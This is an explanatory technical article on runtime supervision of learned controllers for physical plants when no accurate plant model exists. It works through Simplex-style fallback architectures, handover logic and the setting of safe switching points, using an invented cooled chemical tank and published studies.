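# Supervising learned controllers when no accurate model of the system exists

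## Learned controllers, supervisors and the missing model

A controller reads measurements from a physical system and adjusts the system in response, as when a thermostat switches a boiler or an autopilot moves an aircraft's control surfaces. Engineers call the physical system the plant. A person writes the rule that turns measurements into actions in a conventional controller, while a learned controller gets its rule from data or from trial and error. The learned rule is often a neural network that nobody can check line by line. The supervisor is everything outside the learned controller that can limit, replace or stop its commands. Supervision is hardest where nobody has trustworthy equations for the plant, since the standard ways of proving a control system safe start from those equations.

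Learned controllers already run industrial equipment. The Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2025) announced that several of its learning agents directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. It reports 10 to 15% less use of steam and of amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gases), but these results were initial and a detailed evaluation was still under way. At Evonik's plants in Marl and Antwerp, by contrast, models only recommend settings, and operators review them before adjusting anything, according to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*. Savings figures in this field need some caution. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted Google's claim of a 40% cut in cooling energy for lacking peer review and reproducibility. Even a reliable savings figure doesn't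 show how a controller behaves when something goes wrong.

### Feedback and the cooled tank

An invented example of a plant is a chemical tank in which a reaction gives off heat and a coolant carries it away. The temperature is normally between 70 and 80 °C and must never exceed 95 °C. A cooling valve opens anywhere from 0 to 100%, and a thermometer gives a reading every 10 seconds.

Suppose the target is 75 °C and the thermometer shows 78. The controller subtracts the target from the reading, gets an error of 3 °C and opens the valve further. The tank cools, the next readings are lower, and the controller eases the valve back. This loop of measuring, comparing and acting is called feedback, and the valve is the actuator, the part that does the physical work. Feedback works even if nobody knows why the tank warmed up, but its effects are delayed. Coolant has to flow and the contents have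 to give up their heat, so an adjustment may take several readings to show. A controller that reacts too strongly in the meantime keeps opening the valve, overcools the tank, and then overshoots in the other direction.

The most familiar feedback rule is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. It sets the valve opening *u* from the error *e*, here the measured temperature minus the target:

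$$u(t)=u_0+K_p\,e(t)+K_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau+K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The constant *u*₀ is the valve opening that normally holds 75 °C. The proportional term responds to the present error. With *K*ₚ at 4 percentage points of valve opening per degree, an error of 3 °C adds 12 points. The integral term adds up past errors and so removes a lasting offset, such as one caused by warmer coolant in summer. The derivative term opens the valve early when the temperature is climbing fast. An engineer tunes three constants, called gains, and can explain what each one does.

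### How a controller learns its rule

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. For the tank, it might compute the next valve position from the last few temperatures and the current valve position. A learned policy usually has far more than three constants. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) used a neural network with 266,280 constants to control the Tokamak à Configuration Variable (TCV), a Swiss research machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic coils.

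Reinforcement learning produces such a policy by trial and error. A designer writes a reward, a number that scores each moment of operation. The algorithm then searches for the policy π with the highest expected total,

$$E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In a common version the current policy acts for a while, and the algorithm estimates from the results a value *Q*(*s*, *a*): the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on. It shifts the policy towards actions with a higher *Q*, and the round begins again. Degrave and colleagues ran 5,000 simulators in parallel, generally for one to three days, to train a policy.

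For the tank, the reward might subtract a little for coolant used and more for every reading outside 70 to 80 °C. A policy trained this way can control the tank very well at 75 °C but act arbitrarily at 92 °C if training seldom reached that temperature. Designers can penalise dangerous states heavily. On the simulated TCV, for example, crossing certain limits ended the run and brought a large negative reward. Such penalties should make dangerous behaviour rarer, but they don't rule it out.

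The trial and error rarely starts on the running plant. An untrained policy typically begins as random numbers, and training one directly on an industrial plant would take a prohibitive amount of data, according to *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020). *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) adds that, in data centres, errors made while learning could overheat the equipment and shut servers down. Most of the learning therefore happens on a simulator or from records. Some designers also build in conventional control from the start. In *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) put a PID layer inside the policy, and the combination outperformed both a plain learned policy and a fixed PID controller. They tested it only in simulation, on a stirred-tank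 reactor similar to the invented tank.

### Four states of knowledge

"No accurate model" can mean quite different things, and how much a supervisor can promise depends on which.

In the mildest case engineers know the equations and are unsure of some numbers in them. A spacecraft manoeuvring near another one in circular orbit is an example. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give its motion as

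$$\ddot{x}=3n^2x+2n\dot{y}+\frac{u_1}{m},\qquad \ddot{y}=-2n\dot{x}+\frac{u_2}{m},$$

where *x* and *y* are the distances between the two craft, *n* is the orbital rate, *u*₁ and *u*₂ are thrusts and *m* is the mass. If nobody knows exactly how much fuel is aboard, the uncertainty enters through *m* alone. A cautious engineer can design for the heaviest plausible craft, on which the thrusters have the least effect.

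Other models are accurate only near one operating point. Engineers conventionally control a tokamak with PID loops designed from linearised equations, which are straight-line approximations around a chosen state. As the targets change during a run, the control system has to switch to different gains, a practice known as gain scheduling, and engineers have to substantially redesign the controller for a new plasma shape. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control* (2020) similarly replaces a distillation column's complex dynamics with a linear model around its steady state. Even this simplified column responds strongly to some combinations of inputs and hardly at all to others, so a test of one combination is a poor guide to the next.

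A simulator can cover a much wider range and still differ from reality. Degrave and colleagues knew that theirs represented the plasma poorly in some regions, so they trained the policy to avoid them. They also could not know the exact pressure, current profile and resistivity the plasma would have in the real experiment, so for each simulated run they drew new values from ranges based on past experiments and hid them from the policy. The finished policy ran on the real machine without further tuning and kept plasma current and shape within the team's target accuracy. This impressive transfer relied on the team already knowing a good deal about where their simulator was wrong.

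In the extreme case, operating records are the only information available about the system. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, controlled the chiller plants of a university campus and of a mixed commercial building without a physics model of either. The controller used 50 measurements to choose 12 settings every five minutes, and a month of operation yielded about 10,000 examples. The team trained a group of networks on these examples to predict energy use and 24 quantities that had to stay within limits. At each step, the controller scored 100,000 candidate actions, discarded those predicted to violate a limit, and chose from the rest. Disagreement among the networks counted against an action. Energy use fell by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other.

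Learning from operating records can combine fragments of past operation, as *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (2022) explains, but it cannot discover an operation that the records lack. Years of records from good operation at 70 to 80 °C contain almost no information about how the tank behaves at 90 °C.

### Why a response at one point need not hold at another

In a linear plant, doubling the input doubles the response, wherever the plant starts from. Few real plants are linear over their whole range. Chemical reactions generally speed up as they warm, so opening the tank's valve by 10 points might lower the temperature by 2 °C at 75 °C but only slow its rise at 90 °C. An engineer who measured the valve's effect at 75 °C would therefore overestimate its cooling effect at 90 °C, where accuracy matters most.

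Some nonlinear effects are abrupt. On the TCV tokamak, when the current in a coil changes direction and the controller asks for too little voltage, the power supply can stick at zero output for an extended period. Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, cite a larger case from the Joint European Torus. When operators there raised the plasma current from 3 to 3.5 million amperes, the share of runs ending in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma, rose from about 20% to about 50%.

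Safety limits lie outside normal operation, more or less by design, so a supervisor has the least data about the conditions in which it must act.

### What a proof needs, and what can stand in for one

A tank at 90 °C is within its 95 °C limit, but if it is warming by 2 °C per reading and extra coolant takes a minute to have any effect, it will exceed the limit whatever anyone does. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that satisfy a limit now from the states that will continue to satisfy it under a given controller. For a supervisor, the relevant set is the recoverable region, the states from which a fallback controller can still keep the plant within its limits. The fallback is a simpler, trusted controller or shutdown sequence. Proving that a state is in the recoverable region requires knowing how the plant will behave from then on, and a model supplies that knowledge.

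One of their examples shows how a valid proof can fail to ensure safety when its model is wrong. A car drives towards a wall with a maximum braking of 1 unit, so at speed *v* it needs a distance of *v*²/2 to stop. At a speed of 2, the proof certifies any distance of 2 or more. If the real brakes deliver only 0.8, the car needs 2.5 and will hit the wall from any certified distance below that. Engineers can allow for this by putting an error band around the model, but somebody then has to justify the band.

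The learned controller can stay a black box. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) enforces the safety requirement for any learned controller, but it needs models of the plant and the simple backup controller. In surveys such as *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024), "model-free" describes how a policy is learned and leaves open whether the safety argument needs a model. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) learns the switching rule itself without equations for the plant. However, its guarantee applies to the optimal solution of the learning problem, and its experiments used aircraft models, which allow unlimited crashes during training that would be unacceptable on a real tank.

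The remaining evidence is weaker. Measured responses can stand in for theory, and there is precedent for this, since aircraft engineers mostly take their aerodynamic models from flight tests, as Wang and colleagues point out. Simulations across a range of plausible parameters also help, as does a long service record for the fallback. A prediction made before the experiment is a more demanding test. Wang and colleagues built a model from physics and data from 311 TCV runs, only five of them in the high-performance regime they cared about, and used it to plan how to shut the plasma down. They then raised the current by 20%, to a level for which they had no shutdown data, and predicted the outcome in advance. Both attempts succeeded.

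The same campaign shows the limits of such evidence. An earlier run failed because a small error in the gap between plasma and wall made the plasma much less stable, and the training had not included errors of that sort. After the team added them to the training, later runs survived similar errors. The experiment had nine runs, two of them for debugging, and the team urges caution about the statistics. The results support small steps beyond the data but do not amount to a proof about every state.

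### The supervised loop

In a plain feedback loop, the controller's command goes straight to the actuator. In a supervised loop, the learned controller proposes a command, and a monitor checks from measurements whether the controller and the plant are behaving as expected. Switching logic then selects either the learned controller's command or that of a fallback controller. This arrangement is called the Simplex architecture. In the tank, the learned controller might propose a valve opening of 35% every 10 seconds until the monitor detects that the temperature is rising too fast. The switching logic then switches control of the valve to the fallback, which opens it fully.

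A supervisor has to hand control to the fallback early. Miller and colleagues show with counterexamples that it can switch too late if it waits until it predicts that the learned controller will break a limit, because inertia and delay may already have put the plant in a state from which the fallback cannot recover it. Switching at the edge of the recoverable region avoids this but causes some unnecessary interruptions.

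Hobbs and colleagues see a major advantage in the supervisor not depending on how the learned controller works, because engineers can then retrain the controller without verifying the supervisor again. This seems right if the supervisor relies on a sound model, but the argument is weaker if it relies on test data, since a retrained controller may take the plant to conditions that no test covered.

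A supervisor can intervene in three ways. One is to limit the command, which restricts control authority (how far and how fast the controller may move the actuator). A rule that keeps the tank's valve between 20 and 80% needs only the calculation max(20, min(80, *u*)) and no model. But it guarantees little, because the tank may still overheat slowly with the valve at 20%, and the upper limit can restrict cooling when the tank needs more.

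A supervisor can correct the learned controller's command using a safety filter, which sends the actuator the command closest to the proposed one that keeps the plant safe, perhaps 48% instead of 35%. This disturbs normal operation the least but requires the most knowledge, because the filter must predict the effect of every command it might choose.

A supervisor can also replace the controller. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a hard turn and the aircraft went into a dive. An automatic system took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The same logic applies when the controller being replaced is a neural network instead of a pilot. Engineers need to know how the plant behaves only under the fallback, the controller that takes over, and they can often test this on the plant itself. This is a large advantage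 when there is no good model, and it makes the fallback the natural part to design first.

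## Choosing a fallback controller

The fallback controller has to bring the plant to safety from whatever state the learned controller leaves it in. The Simplex architecture began as a way to try out new control software in working factories. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a production line whose manager blocked an improvement that had already worked on a pilot plant, because the last change to the control code had stopped the line and cost thousands of dollars. Simplex pairs the new controller with a different one that engineers already trust. The two can issue different commands as long as both keep the plant out of harmful states. Running copies of the program on several computers and following the majority would not have helped, because an upgrade to a minority of the copies has no effect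 and a faulty upgrade to the majority brings the plant down.

### How Simplex works

The Simplex literature calls the learned controller the advanced controller, the fallback the baseline controller and the switching logic the decision module. When the learned controller proposes a valve opening of 35%, the decision module uses the tank's temperature, its rate of rise and the valve position to calculate whether the tank would still be in the recoverable region at the next reading. If it would, the module sends the learned controller's command to the valve; otherwise, it sends the fallback's command.

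This check does not test whether 35% is a good command. Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, contrasts this with sorting, where a simple routine can check that a complicated program's output is in order. There is often no such test for a controller's command, but the command is safe to carry out as long as the simple controller can recover from the result. Simplex therefore rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the rest, so a learned controller can keep wasting coolant without triggering a handover.

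Sha also requires that faults in the complex controller cannot corrupt the fallback or the architecture around it, and that the fallback runs on time. A learned controller stuck in a loop can use up the computing time that the fallback needs. One remedy in the 1995 design is to give the safety controller higher priority on the processor. Sha and colleagues demonstrated the design with a personal computer balancing an inverted pendulum, and invited the audience to rewrite the controller and insert any bugs they liked. They report that these changes could improve control but not worsen it. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applied the design to neural networks controlling a pendulum and a small rover, with a monitor that can respond to the network's behaviour as well as to the state of the plant.

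### Where the guarantee uses a model

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, state the guarantee precisely. Let *f*(*s*, *a*) be the state that follows when the plant is in state *s* and receives command *a*. Let β(*s*) be the fallback's command in state *s*, and *U* the set of unsafe states. The recoverable region *R* is the largest set for which

$$s\in R\;\Rightarrow\; f(s,\beta(s))\in R,\qquad R\cap U=\varnothing .$$

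The supervisor hands control to the fallback whenever *f*(*s*, *a*) lies outside *R*. If the plant starts in *R*, either the proposed command keeps it there, or the fallback acts and, by the first condition, also keeps it there. The same holds at every later step, so the plant never reaches an unsafe state, however the learned controller chooses *a*.

The function *f* is the plant model, and the argument uses it twice. The handover rule uses it to predict the plant's state one step ahead, which for the tank is 10 seconds. Engineers can nearly do without a model here. One method Phan and colleagues list is to shrink *R* by the furthest the plant can move in one step. If the tank cannot warm by more than 2 °C between readings, handing over 2 °C early is enough.

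The definition of *R* requires much more, because it covers everything that happens under the fallback from then on. Phan and colleagues model a pendulum on a cart as *ẋ* = *Ax* + *BV*, where *x* holds the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pendulum, and *V* is the motor voltage. A standard optimisation turns the matrices *A* and *B* into a fallback controller and a matrix *P*. From any state with *x*ᵀ*Px* ≤ 1, the fallback keeps the cart within 1 metre of the centre and the pendulum within 15° of upright, for ever. Because *P* is computed from *A*, an error in *A* makes this region wrong too.

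*RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) addresses plants that change after the design is finished. For example, damage to the cart's wheels raises the friction, which alters *A*, and the old region may then include states from which the fallback fails. *RSimplex* adds a monitor that estimates how far the plant's motion departs from the model. When the estimate passes a threshold, the supervisor switches to a fallback built to tolerate such departures. The method still needs known bounds on how large the departure can be, and it assumes that sensors and actuators keep working, so it would not cover a stuck cooling valve.

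Maderbacher and colleagues point out that many papers on Simplex avoid this difficulty by assuming the fallback has already been verified. They add that calculated regions tend to be too small because approximation errors build up, which causes needless handovers. Their system enlarges the region during operation. After a handover, it uses the model to check whether the fallback could have handled the state that the handover avoided, and adds that state if so. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) object that existing fallback designs set no deadline for correcting a dangerous course. For example, a fallback that held the tank at 93 °C all day would satisfy the 95 °C limit but leave only 2 °C for the next disturbance.

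### Black-Box Simplex

Verifying a fallback in advance is hard when the plant is nonlinear. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that proof with a check at every step. The fallback produces a list of commands that begins with the learned controller's proposal and continues with a plan for reaching safety. The decision module simulates the whole list. If the plant would stay within its limits throughout, and indefinitely afterwards as the last command repeats, the module stores the list and sends the first command to the plant. If not, it discards the list and sends the next command from the list it stored earlier.

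In the tank, the learned controller might propose a valve setting of 35%, and the fallback might complete the list as 35, 60, 80, 80. The list passes the check and the valve goes to 35%. Ten seconds later the learned controller proposes 10%, but no list starting with 10% passes. The valve then goes to 60%, the second entry in the stored list.

The stored list is safe at the start, and only another safe list can replace it, so there is always a safe list to follow. This proof holds even if the fallback is a neural network that gives a wrong answer or none. A check that takes too long counts as a rejection.

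In one simulation, 12 robots started around a circle and crossed to the opposite side. The decision module rejected the proposed list 10 times, and the robots stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the minimum of 1.7. Another simulation sent F-16 aircraft towards the centre of a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for pairs of aircraft. When the networks alone controlled three aircraft, two passed within 175 feet of each other; anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. Black-Box Simplex, with its limit set to 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft farther apart than necessary, at 5,342 feet. Black-Box Simplex allowed 1,600 feet and so disturbed the planned routes less. With 15 aircraft, the smallest distance under Black-Box Simplex was 1,500.5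 feet.

That last margin of half a foot is possible because the check used the same equations as the simulated aircraft. On real aircraft, model error could easily exceed it, though the 1,500-foot limit is already larger than the near-collision distance. Mehmood and colleagues accept that checking an uncertain plant requires an accurate model of it, but don't consider this "overly burdensome", since conventional proofs require one too. This is a fair answer to someone choosing between two kinds of proof, but it doesn't help an engineer who has no such model.

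The check can allow for errors of known size by computing every state the plant might reach. For seven robots with small random disturbances, this took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop. But the set of possible states grows with every step, because a fixed list of commands does not react to new measurements. Writing the list can also require a model, because an ordinary controller gives only one command at a time. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*, by Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, produces a list from such a controller by simulating the plant after each command.

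### Neural Simplex

In early versions of Simplex, the advanced controller stayed off after a handover until a person switched it back on. Phan and colleagues designed Neural Simplex to correct the learned controller and then return control to it. While the fallback runs the plant, the learned controller runs in shadow mode, meaning it continues to propose commands but they are not applied to the plant. A simulator computes the state each command would have led to. Commands that would have taken the plant out of the recoverable region receive a large penalty, and the training algorithm updates the policy after every step.

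They tried this on a simulated rover with 32 distance sensors, driving to a target among 12 obstacles. The fallback brakes to a stop, turns to a safe heading and moves off. Over 10,000 runs, the supervisor handed control to the fallback in 456, which gave about 71,000 updates. They then tested the learned controller without a supervisor from 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, it produced an unrecoverable command in 100 runs and reached the target in 865. After retraining, it produced one in 8 runs and reached the target in 970. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped much less, with unrecoverable commands in 78 runs and the target reached in 879, probably because retraining concentrates on states near the edge of the recoverable region. The obstacles were the same in training and testing, so the results are weak evidence of how the controller would perform in new surroundings.

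A second study used a simulated insulin pump with a deliberately undertrained controller. The supervisor switched to the fallback controller in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the next 9,600.

Another of their experiments compared two ways to train a controller with its supervisor switched on. In one, the fallback's safe command replaced each unrecoverable command, and the policy learned only from the replacement. In the other, the policy received a penalty for the unrecoverable command itself. In testing, policies trained the first way proposed unrecoverable commands in all 1,000 runs, while those trained the second way did so in none. If a supervisor replaces unsafe commands during training without penalizing them, the controller may not learn which commands are dangerous.

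Neural Simplex relies on a model even more than the original Simplex does. It uses the model to define the recoverable region and to predict what each proposal would have done. In the insulin and pendulum studies, it also simulated 10 steps ahead before returning control. For the tank, if the valve was 70% open at 84 °C, engineers cannot tell from records alone what a 10% opening would have done. Without a model, they can still log each handover, retrain the controller away from the plant and test it again before putting it back in control.

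### Fallbacks that need little knowledge of the plant

Each simpler fallback depends on an assumption that may not hold. Suppose the supervisor hands control to the fallback when the tank's temperature reading is 84 °C (the switching point), and the valve is normally at 35%.

A shutdown requires engineers to know only that the stopped plant is safe. For the tank, it might mean stopping the feed of reactants and fully opening the coolant valve. A shutdown is dangerous if the process continues without its controls. The tank's contents keep reacting for a while after the feed stops, so a power failure that also closes the coolant valve could cause the overheating the shutdown was meant to prevent. Engineers can fit the valve with a spring that opens it when power fails. Overcooling is also risky if the feed continues, because unreacted material can accumulate in the cold tank and release its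 heat all at once when the tank warms.

Holding the last command needs no knowledge of the plant, but it assumes that the last command was a good one. It suits a short interruption, such as the learned controller's computer restarting while the tank sits steadily at 75 °C. It is a poor response to a bad command because it keeps applying that command. It also gives up feedback, so in a tank where the reaction speeds up with temperature, a fixed valve opening may not keep the tank at any temperature for long.

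A slow ramp moves the actuator to a setting that past operation has shown to be safe. The gradual change avoids shocks to pipes and to other equipment sharing the coolant, but it takes time. A ramp from 30 to 80% at 2 points per reading lasts 25 readings, or a little over four minutes. A tank that starts at 84 °C is 11 °C below its limit, so it would pass the limit before the ramp ended if it warmed by more than 0.44 °C per reading on average. The setting may also stop being safe when the feed or the coolant temperature changes.

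A conservatively tuned PID loop, meaning one with low gains, does react to such changes. Low gains protect against oscillation, but the response can be too weak for an emergency. With a normal opening of 35% and a gain of 2 points per degree, the proportional term alone would not open the valve fully until the tank reached 107.5 °C, compared with 91.25 °C at a gain of 4. The integral term opens the valve further over time, but possibly too slowly.

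A stored sequence of commands can carry out a manoeuvre that no single setting could, such as opening the valve wide and then easing it back before the tank gets too cold. Without a model to check the sequence, the evidence that it is safe has to come from tests that started from similar conditions. The sequence is unsafe if the plant starts from different conditions or is disturbed partway through.

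No single fallback suits every cause of a handover. A PID loop is a reasonable choice if the learned controller has malfunctioned and the thermometer still works. If the thermometer is stuck at 78 °C, the PID loop will calculate its commands from that false reading, so it is safer to stop the feed and open the valve fully.

### Plants with no safe stop

A fallback controller cannot just switch off an aircraft's controls in flight. In the F-16 simulations, the initial safe sequence had every aircraft fly in clockwise circles indefinitely. Mehmood and colleagues suggest circling for fast fixed-wing aircraft because it gives people time to intervene. Real aircraft run out of fuel, so circling keeps them safe only for a limited time. Tokamaks pose a similar problem on a scale of seconds, because an uncontrolled end to the plasma is the accident operators want to avoid.

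The Boeing 777 carries a complete second controller. According to Sha, the normal control software is new and complex, while the secondary controller is based on control laws that had been used on the Boeing 747 for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the envelope in which the secondary controller is stable. A long service record is valuable evidence for a fallback, and it doesn't depend on having a correct model. But this record came from a different aircraft, so someone still had to establish how closely the 777's response matches the 747's.

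Medical pumps show that "off" can mean different things. For a pump that gives morphine when the patient presses a button, stopping the drug leaves the patient in pain but prevents an overdose from growing. Insulin is harder, because stopping the pump does not remove the insulin already delivered, and the patient will soon need more. Phan and colleagues modelled it with the equations

$$\dot G=-p_1G-p_2I+p_3,\qquad \dot I=-k_eI+\frac{k_a}{V_I}\,x,\qquad \dot x=-k_ax+u .$$

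Here *G* is how far the patient's blood glucose is above the target of 7.8 mmol/L, *I* is the insulin in the blood, *x* is the insulin still under the skin and *u* is the pump rate. The other symbols are constants that differ from patient to patient. After the fallback sets *u* to zero, insulin under the skin keeps entering the blood for some time and glucose keeps falling. The supervisor therefore has to stop the pump while glucose is still normal.

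In this study, a state counts as recoverable if glucose never falls below 4 mmol/L with the pump off. The test does not check the upper limit of 11 mmol/L. In the equations, *G* settles at *p*₃/*p*₁ above the target once the insulin has gone, which could be dangerously high for some patients. A person with type 1 diabetes also cannot go without insulin for long, so switching the pump off can only be the first stage of a fallback. A second stage might restore the patient's usual background dose once glucose has stopped falling, much as the tank's valve might go to a known setting. Phan and colleagues note that a controller may perform badly because it was trained with constants that do not fit the patient. The same mismatch would distort the test of whether the fallback can recover.

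### The handover itself

A controller with an integral term accumulates past error, and it can do harm if the accumulated value is wrong at the moment of handover. Suppose the tank's fallback sets the valve to 35 + 4*e* + *I*, where *e* is the temperature minus 75 °C and *I* is the integral term, which grows by 0.02 points per second for every degree of error. If this fallback runs in the background while the learned controller holds the tank at 73 °C for an hour, its error is −2 °C throughout and *I* falls to −144. When the tank then heats up to 84 °C and the supervisor hands over, the fallback calculates 35 + 36 − 144 = −73 and shuts the cooling valve.

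The usual fix is to reset *I* at every reading so that the fallback's output equals the current valve command. Engineers call this bumpless transfer. With the valve at 62% and the tank at 84 °C, the supervisor sets *I* to 62 − 35 − 36 = −9, and the fallback starts from 62% without a jump.

Bumpless transfer is a mistake, however, when the current command is the reason for the handover. If the learned controller has left the valve at 20%, matching it sets *I* to −51. At an error of 9 °C the integral term recovers 1.8 points per reading, so it needs almost five minutes to undo the offset. A safer rule for the tank is

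$$I=\max(0,\;u-35-4e),$$

where *u* is the current valve opening. With the valve at 20%, the fallback jumps straight to 71%. With the valve at 80%, it starts from 80% and does not suddenly reduce the cooling.

The derivative term also needs earlier readings, which a fallback lacks if it only starts receiving measurements when it takes over. For planned upgrades, Sha and colleagues feed measurements to the new controller and wait for its output to settle before connecting it to the plant. There is no time for this in an emergency, so the fallback should receive every reading from the beginning.

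### Preventing rapid switching and returning control

If the supervisor both took over and returned control at 84 °C, ordinary noise that produced readings of 84.1, 83.9 and 84.2 °C would change the controller three times in half a minute and might throw the valve back and forth each time. Hysteresis, the use of separate thresholds for the two directions, prevents this. The tank's supervisor might take over at 84 °C and return control only below 79 °C. The simulated rover's supervisor left a similar gap. At the rover's full speed of 0.8 metres per second, the recoverable region required 0.41 metres to the nearest obstacle, but the supervisor returned control only at 0.81 metres or more.

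A minimum dwell time, which keeps the fallback in charge for a set period, deals with slower cycles. Switching back and forth between two controllers can make a plant unstable even if each would be stable by itself. Suppose each controller has a measure of how far the plant is from its target, this measure shrinks at a rate λ while that controller is active, and a change of controller can raise the measured value by a factor of up to μ. If the controllers change every τ seconds, the value is multiplied by at most μe^(−λτ) each time, and it shrinks overall if

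$$\tau>\frac{\ln\mu}{\lambda}.$$

With μ = 3 and λ = 0.005 per second, the minimum dwell time is 220 seconds, or 22 readings. The formula assumes that both controllers are stable, which nobody has shown for the learned one, so it is at best a starting point for tests. The dwell time must apply only to the fallback, because a rule that kept the learned controller running for 220 seconds would prevent the supervisor from switching to the fallback when necessary.

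The learned controller's proposals in shadow mode give some evidence of whether it has recovered, whereas a temperature below 79 °C does not show that it has. Sha and colleagues observe that the outputs of different controllers often agree closely when a plant is far from its target, since any reasonable controller will push hard in the same direction. So even without a model, a supervisor can tell that the learned controller should not get control back if it proposes closing the valve while the fallback is cooling the tank from 88 °C.

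Phan and colleagues argue that the exact condition for returning control to the learned controller does not affect safety, because the supervisor can always take over again. This is true if the recoverable region is correct. If engineers have only estimated it from tests, the estimate may prove wrong each time the system reaches the region's edge, so it makes sense to limit the number of returns. For example, after a third handover in one day, the tank's supervisor could keep the fallback in charge until an operator has found the cause. When control goes back, the learned controller can start from the fallback's current valve position and move the valve by no more than 2 points per reading for the first few minutes.

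## Measuring the limits and setting the switching point

In the examples above, the tank's fallback took over at 84 °C, a figure chosen only for illustration. Engineers have to derive the real switching point from measurements. They also have to record the conditions under which it holds, because a figure found with cold coolant and half the usual feed may be too high on a hot day at full production. The safe envelope is the set of measured conditions in which they accept operation as safe.

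### Starting from the harm

The tank could burst if a reaction produces heat faster than the coolant removes it. The 95 °C limit should therefore come from laboratory tests of the tank's contents, since operating records alone can miss this hazard. In December 2007, a reactor at T2 Laboratories in Florida exploded after a runaway reaction. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2009) concluded that an inadequate cooling system was the likely cause. According to EHS Today's *CSB: Inadequate Reactor Cooling System Likely Culprit in T2 Explosion*, an unwanted second reaction started above 390 °F (199 °C), only slightly hotter than normal production. The reactor burst about 10 minutes after the first report of a cooling problem. The company had already had several near misses but had not recognised the hazard behind them.

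A system can be dangerous even within its normal operating range. Processing Magazine's *Chemical Safety Board finds runaway reaction caused Louisville reactor explosion* describes an accident in November 2024 that killed two workers at a caramel-colouring plant. Later tests, which Chemical Facility Security News (2025) quotes, showed that the ingredients could undergo a runaway reaction within the reactor's normal range of temperature and pressure. A safe envelope derived from the plant's successful batches would therefore have included the hazardous conditions.

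The supervisor also needs variables it can measure in time. Unreacted material in the tank is a good warning of trouble, but a laboratory sample that takes an hour comes too late. Engineers can instead estimate the amount by comparing the heat the feed should have released with the heat the coolant has removed, calculated from the coolant's flow and temperature rise. If the coolant has removed much less heat, and the tank has not warmed enough to account for the difference, unreacted material is probably building up. The tank's envelope might therefore combine a maximum tank temperature, a minimum coolant flow, a maximum coolant temperature and a limit on this heat difference.

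### Reading the records

Recording the temperature every 10 seconds produces over 3 million readings a year, but they cover perhaps only five or six cooling faults. Most of the useful information comes from those faults: how fast the tank warmed, how long the valve took to have an effect and how far the temperature rose afterwards.

Engineers should work from the raw readings, because hourly averages can hide a five-minute surge. But they shouldn't calculate the rate from neighbouring readings. If two readings 10 seconds apart are off by 0.5 °C in opposite directions, the calculated rate can be 6 °C a minute even when the tank's temperature is steady. Measuring each rise over two or three minutes is a reasonable compromise.

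The fastest rise on record probably understates how fast the tank's temperature can rise, since operators will have cut most bad episodes short. The records also cover only how the valve was controlled in the past. A learned controller might close the valve at 80 °C, which no operator would do, and produce a faster rise than any on record.

### Testing the fallback from harder conditions

Tests of the fallback fill some of these gaps. Engineers can first fill the tank with warm water to time the valve and the coolant safely, although this doesn't measure the heat of the reaction. Next, they can use the real contents at a reduced feed, hand control to the fallback at 76 °C, and raise the handover temperature to 78, 80 and 82 °C in later tests. They can then repeat the series with warmer coolant and later with the full feed, changing one condition at a time.

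Before each test, the testers should write down the peak temperature they expect. If the tank's temperature exceeds this prediction by more than the sensor error, they should find out why before running a harder test. A shutdown system independent of the supervisor under test must stay active throughout.

Such tests sample points in the recoverable region but do not locate its boundary. Deliberately approaching 95 °C would create the danger the supervisor is meant to prevent, so behavior in the last few degrees has to be extrapolated, which requires a safety margin.

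### Calculating the switching point

Suppose the fastest recorded rise is 1.5 °C a minute. Full cooling takes effect 3 minutes after a reading, counted from the last reading below the switching point, so the 3 minutes include the wait for the next one. The temperature then rises a further 2 °C before it turns, and the sensor errs by up to 0.5 °C. With *r* for the rate, *t* for the delay, *h* for the further rise and *s* for the sensor error,

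$$T_{\text{switch}}=T_{\max}-(r\,t+h+s)=95-(1.5\times3+2+0.5)=88 .$$

The margin is 7 °C and the switching point is 88 °C, a comfortable 8 °C above normal operation.

If a condition missing from the records doubles the warming rate, the tank warms by 9 °C during the delay instead of 4.5 °C. The margin must then be at least 11.5 °C and the switching point at most 83.5 °C. That is only 3.5 °C above normal operation, so an ordinary disturbance might trigger a handover.

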